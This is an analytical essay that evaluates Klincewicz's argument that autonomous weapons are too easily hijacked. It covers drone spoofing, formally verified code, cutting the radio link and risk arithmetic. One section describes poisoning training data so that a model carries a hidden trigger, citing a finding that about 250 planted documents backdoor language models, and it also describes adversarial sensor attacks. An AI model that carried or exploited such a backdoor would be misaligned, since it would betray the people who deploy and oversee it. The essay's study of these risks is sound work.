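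It also says that attackers have exploited only about 1.4% of known vulnerabilities, a share that has held steady. This seems to weaken the second step, because nearly all known vulnerabilities lead to no known attack, let alone a takeover. But Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploited flaws, does not calculate such a ratio, partly because more organisations can now register vulnerabilities, which inflates the total. The ratio also describes software in general, where criminals can pick the easiest victims. An intelligence service targeting one particular weapon would put far more effort into a single flaw.

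Software flaws are being found faster than they are fixed. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access to powerful AI models to find flaws in important software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes a VulnCheck review of the project's public record in November. Of 37,966 findings, 217 were marked as fixed and another 4,866 were with the software's maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that only 15 of the fixes had come since September, while nearly 12,000 new findings were added.

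Human checking is one bottleneck. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), its staff had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws by October. Checking is needed because many reports are wrong. The maintainer of cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of the 34 reports examined. The public record also understates the repairs, because it leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products (Cornelißen, *Glasswing*, 2026).

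A defender has to sort through thousands of doubtful findings, then write and install fixes, while an attacker needs only one finding that works. The defender may have little time. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, found that attacks on five flaws in a medical records program began within 24 hours of the flaws being registered. Few armies could test a fix and install it on every deployed weapon in a day.

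The maker of a weapon has some advantages over a volunteer who maintains free software. It can pay people to fix the vulnerabilities AI finds before the weapon leaves the factory, and the enemy usually can't read its code. These advantages shrink when the weapon contains commercial or open-source components that anyone can study. So far, AI seems to have helped those who find vulnerabilities more than attackers, as a VulnCheck researcher argued in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026).

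### How people have attacked real drones

Klincewicz offers two military cases, and neither involved complex decision software. In 2009 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that militants in Iraq had recorded the camera feeds of American Predator drones. The militants had picked up an unencrypted video signal with cheap commercial software, though Klincewicz says they hacked the drones. They didn't need to exploit a bug, and there was no evidence that they could steer the aircraft. A pilot on the ground flew the Predator and chose its targets.

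The other case is the RQ-170, a stealthy American reconnaissance drone that came down in Iran in December 2011. Iran said it had captured the drone electronically, and American officials blamed a malfunction. Klincewicz says only that hacking is one possibility. In the best-known Iranian account, engineers jammed the drone's communications and fed it false satellite positions. Even if that is right, the weak point was the navigation signal, and much simpler aircraft rely on the same kind of signal.

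Better-documented takeovers also exploit the signals a drone relies on. In 2012 a University of Texas team led by Todd Humphreys used counterfeit GPS signals to mislead a small unmanned helicopter in a demonstration for the US government. The strategist Peter W. Singer said in Vice's *When the Killer Robots Arrive, They’ll Get Hacked* that college students had changed a drone's GPS location with relative ease. Ukrainian forces have used false signals to send Russian attack drones off course, and several companies sell equipment that seizes the radio link of a hobby drone.

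Official audits support Klincewicz better than his own examples do. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office reported that, between 2012 and 2017, military testers had routinely found serious vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapon systems then under development. One two-person team got into a system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. The auditors linked these vulnerabilities to weapons' growing dependence on software and networks. But many of the openings were mundane, such as default passwords that nobody had changed, and a bad password is as dangerous on a simple weapon as on a complex one.

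Klincewicz concludes that autonomous weapons are more likely to be hijacked than any other military system. This is less clear when they are compared with remotely piloted drones. A piloted drone needs a constant radio link, which an attacker can try to seize, while an autonomous one can operate without it for long periods. However, as Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* points out, an autonomous drone is easier to use once stolen, because the thief only has to change its high-level orders rather than reproduce its controls.

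### Firewalls, research and verified code

Klincewicz considers several ways to reduce the risk of hijacking. Engineers could fit weapons with something like the firewalls and antivirus programs on personal computers, and armies could overhaul their safety procedures. Governments could delay deployment until security research was ahead. He thinks this last is possible in principle but unlikely, because each state wants these weapons before its rivals have them.

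His broader reply to all of these is that "there is no computer system that cannot be broken into". He adds that every major military will soon employ professional hackers. That prediction has held up, but the first claim sets too strict a standard for security. A thief can open a bank vault too, and the vault's security depends on how much time and equipment that takes.

The best test of Klincewicz's pessimism is High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started in 2012. Its engineers used formal verification. They wrote an exact description of what a piece of software must do, then constructed a computer-checked mathematical proof that the code always does it. Such a proof covers every possible input, not just the ones tried in ordinary testing.

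One of the test vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter. Nobody could have verified all its software, so the team relied on seL4, a verified operating-system core of fewer than 10,000 lines of C, to isolate the programs on board from one another. In 2015 DARPA gave professional hackers access to one part of the helicopter's computer system and six weeks to reach the rest. They failed to break out of that part or disrupt the flight.

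This is a serious problem for premise 5, at least in its absolute form. Klincewicz reasons as though a weapon were as easy to hijack as its most complicated program. HACMS instead accepted that some programs are unavoidably complex and full of bugs, put barriers around them, and kept the security code simple. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2020) recommends the same strategy in his lectures. A weapon built this way could use an enormous neural network to recognise people and a small, verified program to decide whose orders to accept.

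The helicopter could keep flying without the part that the hackers controlled, but an autonomous weapon has to act on its targeting software's output. An intruder who corrupted that software could therefore still feed the weapon false targets, despite the barrier. A small verified program could limit the damage by preventing the weapon from firing outside a set area or after a set time. But a proof that the weapon attacks only combatants would need an exact description of that requirement, which nobody can write because, as Sharkey complained, programmers have no definition of a civilian.

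### Cutting the link

The remedy Klincewicz takes most seriously is to block all communication with the weapon after launch. He grants that a hijacker would then have no way in, however many bugs the weapon has. But he objects that it would resemble an artillery shell that picks its own target, useful only where little changes, such as in open desert or at sea. He concedes in a note that it might still need satellite positioning, and attackers have fed false positions to real drones. Blocking communication also raises the responsibility gap again.

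The war in Ukraine has partly reversed his point about usefulness, because a weapon that can work without its radio link is more useful there than one that can't. Both sides jam radio links so heavily that a drone that depends on its pilot often loses contact just before it strikes. Developers have responded with software that follows a target the pilot has already selected and completes the attack alone. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to around 70–80%.

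But these drones are much less independent than the weapons Klincewicz has in mind. A person picks the target, and the drone usually flies itself only for the last stretch. A weapon that searched a city for hours could come across a column of refugees, or a ceasefire could begin during the search, and its owner would badly want to call it back. Many units in Ukraine have kept the pilot in control without a radio link by flying drones on a long fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't affect.

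The philosopher David Danks, interviewed in Increment's *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, warns that if a weapon has an off button, the enemy will try very hard to press it. He would rather have a person decide whether to proceed just before the mission starts, and accept that the weapon may be impossible to recall afterwards. Klincewicz doesn't discuss a compromise in which the weapon ignores every message except a cryptographically signed order to stop. Engineers could keep the program that checks the signature small enough to verify. An enemy who stole the key could then disable the weapon but not redirect it.

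### Attacks that need no bug

Even a sealed weapon with flawless code relies on sensor data from its surroundings, and an enemy can alter those surroundings to mislead it. Danks calls this "passive hacking". His example is a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it, which many self-driving systems have misread as a speed limit sign. Nobody has tampered with the car or its software, and the program runs as written. By Klincewicz's definition there is no bug, because the mistake comes from what the network learned and not from the logic of the code.

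Poisoning a network's training data is another such attack. An attacker plants examples in the data so that the network behaves normally until it meets a particular trigger. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found in 2025 that about 250 planted documents were enough to make language models produce gibberish when they met the trigger. The number needed was nearly the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion learned weights. Producing gibberish is much less serious than an attacker taking control of a weapon, but a hidden trigger in a targeting network could make it spare one side's vehicles or attack the other's.

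These attacks support Klincewicz's conclusion better than buffer overflows do. They exploit the learned software that makes a weapon good at telling people apart, and a remotely piloted drone with a human watching the video is much less exposed to them. Verifying the code doesn't stop them. But they usually give the attacker less control than hijacking would. A disguise can cause one wrong decision, or the same wrong decision many times, but it doesn't let the enemy redirect the weapon.

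### The Pentagon's requirements

The conflict that Klincewicz sees in the Defense Department's 2012 Directive 3000.09 is less clear-cut than he suggests. The robustness clause, as he quotes it, covers both unintended attacks and "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", so a weapon that hijackers could easily take would fail this requirement as well as the one for safeguards against tampering. If there is a conflict, it is within the robustness clause, between judging targets well and staying under control, and the safeguards are one means of meeting that clause. The directive's glossary lists cyber attacks, jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure, alongside coding errors, so its drafters had a wider range of threats in mind than the bugs Klincewicz concentrates on.

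He also reads the directive as demanding weapons that nobody can hack, but it calls for minimising failures and for safeguards appropriate to the consequences, which leaves officials to decide how much risk to accept. The 2023 revision keeps this approach, though it refers to cybersecurity instead of "information assurance" and calls for reducing the consequences of failures as well as their probability. Neither version guarantees that a weapon will never fall into the wrong hands, so a government that follows the directive still has to judge how bad that would be.

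## Whether the risk of hijacking outweighs the benefits

Klincewicz's 2015 argument rests on comparing hijacked weapons with soldiers who break the rules. In note 6, he admits that it "depends on a quantitative assessment of risk", which he doesn't attempt.

In the basic form of that assessment, deploying AWS does more harm than good if p × h is greater than b. Here p is the chance that someone hijacks AWS in a given year, h is the harm a hijacking does, and b is the harm a country avoids each year by using AWS instead of soldiers.

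### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country replaces some of its soldiers with 100 AWS and 20 fewer civilians die each year as a result, so b is 20. Each year there is a 10% chance that an enemy hijacks one of the weapons and kills 50 people with it. Hijackings then kill an average of 0.1 × 50 = 5 people a year, so deployment saves a net 15 lives a year. Keeping the soldiers would save more lives only if the yearly chance of a hijacking were above 40%.

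Now suppose that all 100 weapons run the same software, and an attacker who gets into one can use the same flaw to take over the rest. A hijacking then kills 5,000 people instead of 50, and p × h rises to 500, which is 25 times b. Deployment does more good than harm only if p is below 0.4%, or one hijacking in 250 years.

A shared flaw doesn't necessarily raise the average death toll. In the first case, the enemy had a 0.1% chance each year of hijacking any particular weapon. If the chance of losing the whole fleet were also 0.1%, the average would still be 5 deaths a year, but 5,000 people would die at once about every thousand years. The chance would probably be higher than 0.1%, because a flaw that gives access to 100 weapons is worth much more effort to an attacker than one that gives access to a single weapon.

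In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) warns that shared flaws could lead to "mass fratricide", in which many weapons of the same type turn on their own side at once, and he lists hacking among the possible causes. His idea of damage potential also suggests a way to think about h. A weapon's damage potential is the harm it can do before a person can correct it, so it depends on the weapon's task, its surroundings and how long correction takes. In the worst case, the weapon keeps attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. A hijacker would try to delay correction by locking the owner out.

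Nobody has good real-world values for p, h or b. Even b is hard to estimate, because the survey of American troops that Arkin relies on doesn't show how many civilians a robot would have saved.

### From nuclear weapons to hijacked robots

In *Autonomous weapon systems, asymmetrical warfare, and myths*, Klincewicz (2018) tries to supply the missing defence. He wrote the article partly to answer challenges that Marek Pokropski raised at a Polish Academy of Sciences seminar in 2015.

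Klincewicz begins with the objection that his argument assumes consequentialism, the view that only consequences make an act right or wrong. He first replies that he means "consequences" in a broad sense, and that consequences in this sense matter in other moral theories too. He also replies that the case for AWS is itself about consequences, so a critic may answer it in the same terms. The second reply is better, because if Arkin counts the people AWS would spare, he has little ground to object when a critic counts the people hijacked AWS would kill. The first reply is true but helps Klincewicz little, because consequences can matter in a theory that doesn't accept that a gain for some people makes up for a loss to others.

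He then considers whether anyone can estimate the risk. Estimates usually come from past performance, and AWS don't have enough of it. People in the 19th century were in a similar position with electricity in the home, and many predicted disasters. Klincewicz thinks we are better placed because we can reason by analogy from older weapons, much as someone might have used the history of the landline to predict the effects of the mobile phone. For the analogy to work, he has to find a weapon that is similar enough to AWS.

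Klincewicz first considers the crossbow, which made most armour of its time useless. Some people predicted that it would end all wars. He takes their mistake to show that a weapon's historical importance doesn't make it a good guide.

The machine gun seems a closer comparison, since it caused enormous casualties in the First World War and forced armies to find new ways of fighting. But Klincewicz blames much of the slaughter on outdated tactics. He writes that soldiers no longer run at fortified trenches in large numbers, though Russia's infantry assaults on Bakhmut in 2022 and 2023 cast doubt on this. He thinks large human forces are very unlikely to fight all-out battles against AWS.

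Klincewicz settles on an analogy between AWS and nuclear weapons, which can also deliver great lethal force at a distance without directly endangering their user. Nuclear weapons led to mutually assured destruction, the doctrine that any nuclear attack will bring an overwhelming response against cities as well as, or instead of, military bases. He credits this doctrine with helping to keep the major nuclear powers from fighting one another for half a century. So far the analogy favours AWS, because it suggests that they would bring peace. But he admits that the analogy is a poor fit, since AWS couldn't destroy life on earth.

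Klincewicz argues that nuclear weapons later led the great powers, which couldn't safely fight each other, to fight through proxies or against much weaker opponents, as in Vietnam and Afghanistan. The weaker side in such an asymmetrical war can't win a conventional battle, so it looks for a small strike with a large strategic effect, such as shooting down one aircraft to stop a bombing campaign. His main example is 11 September 2001, when a small group hijacked four airliners and drew the United States into long and costly wars. He sees hijacking an AWS as the same kind of strike.

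### What hijackers might do

Klincewicz describes four hijackings:

- Hijackers take over weapons at a base or barracks and make them fire on civilians outside the war zone.
- They take over weapons during a mission and turn them on friendly troops or the troops' own base.
- They make the weapons attack civilians inside the war zone while the owner is trying to win those civilians' support. The owner then has to convince people that a hacker did it.
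- They hold their fire and announce through the media that they could attack, perhaps with demands.

In Klincewicz's fifth scenario, AWS technology spreads to oppressive governments and armed groups. A tyrant's robots would fire on protesters if ordered to. He concedes that hackable weapons might be welcome here, because hacking could be the population's only way to make the fight more equal. This concession weakens his argument only slightly if democracies own most AWS, but rather more if tyrants do.

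The scenarios show why someone might want to hijack an AWS, and why the harm could be greater than from an accident, since a hijacker, unlike a bug, can choose the time and place. But the analogy provides very little evidence about p, because wanting to hijack a weapon doesn't give anyone the skill to do it. Klincewicz himself compares AWS with nuclear weapons, which al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both tried and failed to obtain. AWS would be easier to take, because states guard their warheads far more closely than they could guard thousands of robots in the field. How much easier depends on the security of AWS, which can't be determined from the history of asymmetrical warfare. Klincewicz would need to establish this to support his claim that the vulnerability of AWS will "inevitably" lead to abhorrent consequences.

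Klincewicz also infers too quickly that a strategically successful hijacking would be morally horrific. Threatening a city with hijacked robots might change a government's policy without killing anyone, and an attack on a base would mostly kill soldiers. He expects hijackers to aim for the most abhorrent result they can get. Some terrorists would, but an enemy state might prefer to ground the weapons or copy their technology.

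### Three conclusions of different strength

In the abstract of the 2015 article, Klincewicz concludes only that hijacking undermines one moral justification for AWS. This conclusion needs the least evidence, because anyone who relies on Arkin's argument has to show that p × h is smaller than b, while Klincewicz only has to show that it might well not be. A flaw shared by a whole fleet is enough to show that.

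Other justifications could survive. The philosopher Erich Riesen offers one in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog. He argues that a state fighting a just war should spare its own soldiers unnecessary risk, including the risk of trauma and guilt as well as death. His argument only requires autonomous weapons to obey the laws of war as well as remotely operated weapons do on average, so it doesn't depend on Arkin's claim that robots can behave better than people. Klincewicz's objection still applies, because a weapon that can obey the laws of war at all needs the software he worries about, and hijackers could turn the weapon on the soldiers it was meant to protect. But b now includes the harm that soldiers avoid.

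The 2015 article's closing advice, never to deploy AWS, is harder to justify, because p × h would have to exceed all the benefits of every kind of AWS, including the military ones. The philosopher Maciek Zając (2024) argues that governments have a duty to protect their citizens, so anyone who wants Ukraine, Taiwan or South Korea to give up a potentially transformative weapon needs a very strong reason. His best example of a lawful AWS is an unmanned fighter that attacks only enemy aircraft in airspace closed to civilian traffic. A hijacker might fly it out of that airspace and shoot down an airliner, so h isn't zero. But Klincewicz gives no reason to think that this risk outweighs the value of air defence to a country under attack.

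In 2018 Klincewicz concludes that it is "not morally permissible" to deploy AWS. This conclusion is narrower than his 2015 verdict in one way, because he now excludes missile defences, stationary gun turrets, mines and loitering munitions like the Harpy. But it also requires a moral principle for deciding when a risk makes deployment wrong. He could use Arkin's own way of counting harms to rebut Arkin, but someone who defends AWS on other grounds, such as a country's right to defend itself, need not accept that method.

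### How much failure is tolerable?

Simpson and Müller offer a principle of this kind, though they use it to defend AWS. Engineers design a system to a tolerance level, the degree of reliability it must reach given its value, its cost and who bears the risk. For AWS, Simpson and Müller require that civilians on the other side face a lower risk of unjust death than they would from an all-human army, and that the remaining risk be as low as technology allows. On this view, showing that someone could break into a weapon proves little without showing how often this would happen and who would be harmed.

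They reject just adding up deaths, and illustrate the problem with an example from the philosopher James Lenman. In it, each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 will die. One policy halves everyone's risk, which leaves 20 deaths. Another cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million, which leaves 11 deaths. The second policy saves more lives, but it seems wrong because it makes a million people face five times their original risk for the benefit of everyone else.

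Simpson and Müller think AWS can pass this test, because the risk to enemy civilians would fall and the deploying side's soldiers would face none. But they are considering malfunctions, and hijacking distributes the risk differently. In Klincewicz's first scenario, the victims live outside the war zone, where undisciplined soldiers posed little danger to them. AWS would make these people less safe even if the total number of deaths fell.

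This is probably the best reply available to Klincewicz, though he doesn't make it. It would give him a reason to call deployment wrong even if p × h were smaller than b. But it wouldn't justify a ban over a tiny risk because, as Simpson and Müller point out, forbidding people to impose any risk on others would rule out a lot of ordinary life. The reply is also weaker when the risk falls on citizens of the deploying country, who gain something from its defence, than when it falls on people in a neutral country, who may gain nothing.

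Another problem is measuring the failure rate. Simpson and Müller want governments to license AWS only after thorough testing, as they do with drugs. A regulator can count how many patients in a thousand hallucinate after taking a malaria drug, and expect roughly the same rate next year. Hijackings are harder to predict because hijackers look for flaws the tests missed, and a fleet that nobody has broken into for ten years may be hijacked soon after an enemy finds a new one. Klincewicz comes close to this reply in 2018 when he says that AWS have no record from which to calculate risk, but he treats the missing record as a difficulty for his own argument.

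### Cars, drones and soldiers

Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues that critics hold AWS to a double standard. Hackers could also attack driverless cars, automated medical diagnosis and smart cities, but few people want to stop developing those. He even thinks AWS are in a better position, because they would operate only in militarised zones, where a failure would harm only combatants, while a hacked car could drive into a crowd.

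Neither Dombrovszki nor Zając cites Klincewicz. Philosophers seem to have written very little about the 2015 article, and the most direct discussion of it is Klincewicz's own, from 2018.

That article contains an answer to part of Dombrovszki's objection, although Klincewicz wrote it three years earlier. A hijacker has no reason to keep a weapon in a militarised zone, and might take control of it before it leaves the barracks.

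A fuller reply, which isn't Klincewicz's, is that the same test can give different results for cars and weapons. Scharre puts road deaths in the United States at more than 30,000 a year, and Dombrovszki cites an estimate that human error causes over 90% of traffic accidents. If driverless cars prevented a tenth of those deaths, b would be 3,000 lives a year in one country. Only very large or very frequent hijackings would cancel that out. Nobody has shown that replacing soldiers would save nearly as many people. Still, Dombrovszki is right that a flaw shared by millions of cars could be catastrophic, and anyone persuaded by the fleet example above should worry about cars too.

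Enemies can also hijack remotely operated weapons, which armies already use. Klincewicz says only that weapons under full human control don't pose the same risks on the same scale. Scharre offers some support for this, because a person who has to approve each attack can stop a weapon that starts to fail, but that safeguard disappears if the hijacker takes the operator's place. A better argument is that remotely operated weapons need continual human attention, so someone who stole 100 of them would struggle to use them all at once. Remotely operated weapons also provide part of the benefit that Arkin expects from AWS, since an operator in Nevada has no reason to shoot early out of fear for his life. AWS therefore add less benefit over these weapons than over soldiers on the battlefield, and they are probably more dangerous once stolen.

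Klincewicz considers the objection that enemies can turn human soldiers, who he says can be metaphorically hacked by religions, ideologies and brainwashing. He replies that such soldiers are less lethal than hijacked AWS and attract less media coverage. He adds that soldiers can refuse an illegal order. In 2015 he had presented soldiers' willingness to act outside the chain of command as the problem that AWS would solve, but the same independence protects civilians when the order is criminal.

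Klincewicz could have added that it is hard to turn many people against their own side at once. In 2012, Afghan soldiers and police killed more than 50 of the coalition troops they were working with, but mostly in attacks by one or two men. Whole units have sometimes changed sides with their officers, but nobody can make an entire army do so overnight by finding a single flaw.

### Treaties

Klincewicz thinks that only international treaties, like those on landmines and weapons of mass destruction, could stop AWS from spreading to tyrants and armed groups. He adds that such treaties would help democracies avoid the four hijacking scenarios.

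Zając doubts that a ban would achieve the first of these aims. Terrorist attacks and authoritarian repression are already illegal, and he sees no causal connection between a legitimate government's advanced AWS and a crude killer robot that terrorists build themselves. This is a good objection to the fifth scenario but not to the other four, because hijacking is such a connection. A treaty that only law-abiding governments obey could still stop terrorists who plan to steal a government's weapon.

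Any such treaty is some way off. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), a UN conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028. Brazil and six other countries had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook, but the conference didn't commit to binding rules, and activists blamed Russia and the United States, among others. The talks take place under a convention that 128 countries have ratified, and any one of them can block a decision.

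A government that accepts Klincewicz's argument can keep hijackers from using its own AWS by not deploying any, without waiting for other governments to do the same. But without a treaty, it may then face rivals that deploy them.
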